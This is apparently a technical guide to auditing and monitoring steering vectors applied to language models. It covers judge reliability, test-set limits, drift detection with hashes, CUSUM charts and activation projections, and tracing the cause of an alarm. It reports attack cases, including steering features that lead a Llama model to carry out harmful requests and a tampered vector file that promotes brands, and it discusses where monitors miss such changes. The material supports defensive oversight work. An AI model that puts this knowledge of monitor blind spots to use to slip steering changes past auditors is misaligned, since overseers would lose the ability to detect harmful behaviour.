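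Judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. Ong and colleagues' two judges ranked answers very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.93. One of the researchers then rated 20 answers for each of 15 behaviours, starting from drafts written by a language model. The main judge reached the target correlation of 0.70 with these human ratings on only four behaviours, including detecting harmful intent and showing empathy.

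That check used only twenty answers per behaviour and a single rater, so its result is quite uncertain. The 0.93 may also make the judges look more reliable than they are, because it pools scores for many behaviours. Two judges can agree well overall just by both giving low scores for rare behaviours and high scores for common ones.

Even a decent judge makes small shifts harder to see. If it catches a share $s$ of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, it reports a rate of

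$$s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

when the true rate is $p$. With $s = 0.8$ and $f = 0.02$, true rates of 4% and 9% come out as 5.1% and 9.0%. The gap shrinks from 5 points to 3.9, and detecting it takes about 670 prompts per version instead of 380.

That calculation assumes the judge makes the same errors for every version of the model, which may not be true. A judge that is less accurate in Spanish than in English could miss more harm in the answers produced with a Spanish vector than in the unsteered ones. People should therefore check a sample of answers from each version, including both passed and flagged answers, without knowing which version produced them.

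When harmful answers are rare, it is especially important to check the answers the judge passed. If the judge flags 20 of 400 answers, and human reviewers find harm in 2% of a sample from the other 380, the judge has probably missed about eight harmful answers. That is a lot compared with the 20 it flagged.

### What a finite test leaves open

Even the largest practical test can miss rare failures. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 requests without a failure, and a popular service could receive that many harmful requests in a short time.

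The bound of $3/n$ also applies only to requests like those in the test, and a steered model can misbehave only on very specific requests. Korznikov and colleagues steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with 1,000 sparse autoencoder features. The most harmful feature, for "brand identity", made the model carry out 49 of 100 harmful requests, and 668 features made it carry out at least five. A feature's success on one category of request barely helped to predict its success on another. If a feature makes the model carry out exactly five of the 100 requests, a test of 20 drawn at random from them has about a 1 in 3 chance of missing all five.

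Larger and more varied test sets reduce this risk but can't remove it, and the same is true of jailbreak programs that adapt to the steered model. Results from tests in English are weak evidence of how the model handles harmful requests in other languages, and results from single questions are weak evidence of how it behaves in long conversations or when it can use tools. If the file contains hidden code, no test set is certain to include the inputs that trigger it.

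### Rejecting a vector without alleging tampering

Evidence of harm is enough to reject a suspect vector. If the vector raises harmful compliance above the limit the auditor set in advance, it should not be used, regardless of how the clean reference performs. A clean reference that does just as much harm should not be used either. If the auditor repairs the vector, for example by projection removal, they should rerun the full set of tests on the repaired version. Xiong and colleagues recommend retesting with and without steering whenever the vector, layer or strength changes.

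A significant difference from one reference vector doesn't establish that someone tampered with the suspect vector, because with enough prompts almost any two vectors will differ significantly, including two that nobody has tampered with. Suppose five trusted authors each build a vector for the same trait, and the model carries out 3%, 4%, 4%, 6% and 8% of harmful requests when steered with them. In a large enough test, a suspect vector at 9% would differ significantly from a reference at 4%, but it would hardly stand out from the group of five, as a vector at 40% would.

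A mislabelled batch or a faulty script could still be the cause. Until the auditor has established the cause from the edit history, they should report only that the vector is unsafe and differs from untampered vectors for the same trait.

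## Monitoring for drift after deployment

An auditor approves one combination of steering vector, settings, model and prompt format, tested on one set of requests. Any of these can change after deployment without anyone noticing. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases from 2025, neither involving steering. In the first, rogue employees or bad updates changed the system prompt of xAI's Grok in three incidents. In the second, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them, although they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak.

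| Change after approval | Effect on steering | Check most likely to reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone replaces the vector file | The direction or length differs | Hash check at loading |
| Someone edits the strength, layer or token positions | The same vector acts more strongly or in another place | Intervention log |
| The operator updates or compresses the base model | The vector meets activations it was not built for | Hash check, fixed prompts |
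| Someone edits the system prompt or chat template | The activations shift before steering begins | Hash check, fixed prompts |
| Users send different requests | Steering acts on requests that the tests did not cover | Review of live answers |

### A monitoring routine

1. At every load, recompute the hashes of the vector, settings, model, chat template and steering code. Stop the launch if any of them differs from the approved list.
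2. Log the layer, token positions, strength and size of every intervention.
3. Each day, run a fixed set of prompts, drawn from the pre-release tests, through the same route that users' requests take.
4. Compare the answers with stored answers from the approved version.
5. Score a random sample of live answers.
6. Keep a switch that turns steering off, and test it regularly.

Operators will probably have to build much of this monitoring themselves. In their audit of eight steering libraries, Yan and colleagues found none that audited its operation logs, monitored activations for anomalies or limited the size of an intervention.

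The log should record what happened to the activations, because the settings file records only what should have happened. If $h$ is the activation just before steering and $h'$ the activation just after, the software can check that

$$h' - h = \alpha v$$

up to rounding. In the worked example, the approved vector (4, 0) at strength 0.5 should move every steered activation by (2, 0). A logged change of (2, −1.5) would show that something else was acting at that layer, such as a second vector. Unlike a hash, this check also catches loading code that behaves differently on some requests, provided that it runs on every request and outside the steering library.

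The log should also include the length of $\alpha v$ divided by the length of the activation $h$, since raw steering strengths are not comparable between models. Activation lengths differed by a factor of about 80 across the models in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026).

Disabling a steering vector needs its own safety test. If the vector strengthens refusal, turning it off could make the model less safe, and it may be better to revert to the last approved version or halt completely.

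### Two-sample tests on outputs

A two-sample test asks whether two sets of outputs could plausibly have come from the same system. Suppose the auditor has one set from the approved version and one from today. A permutation test works as follows:

1. Compute a measure of the difference between the two sets, such as the gap in harmful compliance.
2. Shuffle the labels "approved" and "today" at random and compute the measure again.
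3. Repeat this a few thousand times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the real one.

With fixed prompts, the shuffling should only swap the two answers to the same prompt, so that differences between prompts don't add noise.

Drift can also be detected without measuring behaviour. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent models the single letter "x" and recorded the log probabilities of the most likely first tokens. These fluctuate slightly even when the model has not changed, so to compare two sets of requests, the test averages each token's log probability within each set and then takes the mean absolute difference between the averages. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, versus $146 and $332 for two alternatives that compare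 longer answers or benchmark scores.

They then tracked 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. No provider confirmed one, so the number of false alarms is unknown. The test also cannot identify the cause of a change.

The method in a 2026 paper by Chauvin and colleagues needs only the output tokens. It looks for prompts where two candidates for the first output token are almost exactly tied. To find them, it sends random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature (the setting that controls randomness) and keeps those that give different answers. Near a tie, tiny changes have large effects. At a temperature of 0.01, two tokens with equal logits each appear half the time, but raising one logit by 0.01 increases that token's share to 73%.

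Tests that check only the first token can miss a replaced steering vector. If the software steers only the generated tokens, the model chooses the first one before steering begins, so replacing the vector would not affect it. The auditor would have to compare longer answers. *You've Changed* (2025) does this with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions of a text feature, such as sentence length. *API-TAIL* (2026) scores each served answer by its probability under the claimed model, so the auditor doesn't need to generate reference answers. Neither paper tested changes to a steering vector.

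Very sensitive tests also react to harmless changes, such as new hardware. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, test behaviour scores instead and let the auditor set a tolerance $\varepsilon$ for small shifts. Their test resembles a series of bets that the behaviour has changed. The bettor starts with wealth $W_0 = 1$, and each prompt updates it:

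$$W_t = W_{t-1} \times \frac{1 + \phi(b_t) - \phi(b'_t)}{e^{\varepsilon}}$$

Here $b_t$ and $b'_t$ are the scores of the approved and current versions' answers, and $\phi$ is a small neural network trained only on earlier prompts to tell the two apart. If the behaviour has not shifted by more than the tolerance, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the auditor checks it. An ordinary test at the 5% level, repeated every day, would produce a false alarm about once every 20 days.

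Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three chat models to remove their safety training, then tested whether the toxicity of their answers differed from the originals'. For Llama 3, the test detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time within 2,000 answers, and it needed far fewer answers to detect the most altered ones. The false-alarm rate stayed below 5% for all three models.

### Cumulative charts for slow drift

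Suppose the approved version fails on 4% of harmful requests, and the operator runs 200 fixed prompts a day. The expected number of failures is 8, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{200 \times 0.04 \times 0.96} \approx 2.8$. An alarm set three standard deviations above the mean would trigger at 17 failures.

If the failure rate rises to 6%, the expected daily count is 12, and the probability of 17 or more failures in a day is only about 9.4%. The alarm would take about eleven days on average to trigger. Each day's count is compared with the limit separately, so a week of 13s and 14s would not trigger it.

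A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart keeps a running total of the excess. If $D_t$ is the number of failures on day $t$,

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + D_t - k)$$

with $C_0 = 0$, and the alarm sounds when $C_t$ reaches a limit $h$. *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives a formula for $k$ in terms of the acceptable mean $\mu_a$ and the mean $\mu_d$ that the chart should detect quickly:

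$$k = \frac{\mu_d - \mu_a}{\ln(\mu_d/\mu_a)} = \frac{12 - 8}{\ln 1.5} \approx 9.9$$

Rounding gives $k = 10$. With $h = 10$, six invented days might look like this:

| Day | Failures | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 |
| 3 | 14 | 5 |
| 4 | 13 | 8 |
| 5 | 11 | 9 |
| 6 | 14 | 13 (alarm) |

No single day comes near 17. On average, the cumulative chart detects the rise to 6% in about half the time, and it also gives slightly fewer false alarms:

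| Rule | Average wait after a rise to 6% | Average time between false alarms at 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 17 or more failures in one day | 10.6 days | 330 days |
| Running total of 10 or more | 5.5 days | 400 days |

The single-day limit can detect large, sudden jumps faster, so operators often run both checks, according to the textbook. The textbook also suggests starting the total at $h/2$ after a repair, in case the repair failed.

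These waiting times assume that every prompt has the same chance of failing each day. When the prompts are fixed, the daily failure count usually varies less than this assumption implies. If the same 8 prompts always failed and the other 192 never did, the count would be 8 every day, and a count of 10 would be a strong signal. The operator should therefore run the approved version repeatedly and set the limits from the variation in those runs.

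The baseline also has to be accurate. If it was estimated at 4% but the true rate was 5% from the start, the cumulative chart would sound an alarm roughly every three weeks without any drift. An estimate of 4% from 400 answers has a standard error of about one percentage point, so an error of this size would not be unusual.

Drift limits set for one model may not suit another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed drift rules on GPT-4o mini and applied them unchanged to two other models. A cumulative-sum rule caught 6 and 1 of 18 drifting conversations, respectively. A simpler threshold caught 11 and 16, but raised false alarms in 6 and 3 of 12 stable conversations. Performance in some conversations declined from the first turn, so a baseline taken from them already included the decline. The baseline for a steering vector should therefore come from the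 approved version before release, not from its first week in use.

All these methods need failures to accumulate, and users keep receiving answers from the system in the meantime. If a service gets 10,000 harmful requests a day, a rise in the failure rate from 4% to 6% means 200 more harmful answers daily. Users would receive about 1,100 of these extra answers before the cumulative chart raises an alarm, and about 2,100 before the single-day limit does. With 1,000 test prompts a day, even the single-day rule would detect the rise in less than two days on average. For planned changes, the operator can avoid most of this harm by running the test prompts on the new version before releasing it.

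### Monitoring activations

Changes inside the model might show up before anyone notices bad answers. *Persona Vectors* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) finds directions for traits such as sycophancy and harmful intent, then projects activations onto them while the model is running, according to the summary in *Nautilus Compass* (2026). For a fixed prompt set and a trait direction $d$, the drift since approval is

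$$\Delta = \frac{(\bar h_{\text{now}} - \bar h_{\text{approved}}) \cdot d}{\|d\|}$$

where $\bar h$ is the mean activation over the prompts.

For a steered model, $\Delta$ is most informative when measured a few layers after the steering layer, where the projection reflects both the vector and how the model processes it. Before the steering layer, $\Delta$ can reveal a changed base model or prompt format but nothing about the vector. Immediately after it, a changed vector produces exactly the shift that the intervention log already records.

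The best evidence comes from fine-tuning. The trait-space method computes each direction from 300 activations in the original model, then tracks projections onto those directions through training. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that this monitor separated harmful from harmless fine-tuning almost perfectly, including on three kinds of data not used to build it. But it detected drift at about the same time as the model's answers became measurably misaligned, so it gave little advance warning. The same review notes that no null test has been reported for this method or for *Persona Vectors*. Such a test would show how often the monitor raises an alarm when nothing has changed.

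*The Assistant Axis* (2026) proposes a real-time signal of drift but leaves its use for future work. The signal is a single direction that tracks how close the model is to its usual assistant character. On live traffic, projections onto any such direction will also shift when users change the subject, so an alarm should lead to a check of the answers before anyone attributes the drift to the vector.

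### Models that report steering

Developers can also train a model to report when someone is steering it. *Steering Awareness* fine-tuned seven models on vectors for 500 concepts and tested them on 121 new ones. The best model detected 95.5% of the injected vectors and named the concept for 71.2%, with no false reports when nothing was injected.

Detection depended heavily on the vector's strength and the method used to produce it. A 9-billion-parameter Gemma model detected almost no vectors at strengths below 1 but more than 90% at a strength of 2. It detected at least 64% of vectors from methods whose directions resembled those in its training, but only 1% of those from principal component analysis. A small or unfamiliar hidden component could therefore go unreported.

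The training also made models easier to steer. Even without steering, it raised the share of harmful requests that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model carried out from 1% to 23%. This is a strong reason not to train the deployed model this way. Training a separate copy would avoid the damage, but in an approved steered deployment the answer to "is something steering this model?" should always be yes. Auditors would instead need to check whether the copy's answers mention anything besides the declared trait, which the experiments did not test.

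### An unsupported figure for a runtime defence

A defence that blocks suspicious interventions as they happen would be more valuable than an alarm. Yan and colleagues report that their runtime defence, Scrubbing, cut the success rate of their brand-promoting file by 80%. They give this figure in the abstract, introduction and conclusion, but they neither describe the method in usable detail nor present the experiment behind the number. They say only that Scrubbing suppresses anomalous interventions and makes the changes between layers orthogonal.

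The paper doesn't state which models or brands the figure covers, or whether the 80% is a relative reduction or a drop in percentage points. It also doesn't report how the defence affects legitimate steering, which a filter for unusual activations could easily block. Until those results are available, the figure doesn't justify relying on the defence.

### Tracing an alarm to its cause

When an alarm sounds, the operator should save the logs and current files, move users to the tested fallback, and then rescore the stored baseline answers. If those scores have risen too, the judge has changed and the steered model may be fine.

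Otherwise, the operator reruns the approved version on the current hardware. If its failure rate has also risen, the likely cause is the hardware or serving software, which both versions share. If it still performs as before, the operator takes the deployed version and restores one component at a time, putting back the current one before trying the next. In this invented example, the base model is responsible:

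| Version tested | Harmful compliance rate |
|---|---|
| Approved version | 4.0% |
| Deployed version | 6.2% |
| Deployed, with the approved vector file | 6.1% |
| Deployed, with the approved strength and layer | 6.3% |
| Deployed, with the approved chat template | 6.0% |
| Deployed, with the approved base model | 4.2% |

Distinguishing 4% from 6% takes about 1,900 prompts per version, according to the sample-size formula used for pre-release tests, so the daily set of 200 is too small.

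Sometimes restoring any single component doesn't fix the problem, because two components each cause it or because they only work together. For example, a vector recomputed for a new base model may fail with the old model, and the old vector may fail with the new model, so the operator has to restore both together. In these cases, the operator can start from the approved version and add the new components one at a time, then in pairs.

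If the fixed prompts show no change but live answers have become worse, the operator can replay a sample of recent requests through the approved version. If the approved version fails as often as the deployed one, the users' requests have probably changed, and the approval never covered the new ones. If it fails less often, something in the deployed system has changed that the fixed prompts don't test, and the operator can repeat the restorations with the live requests.
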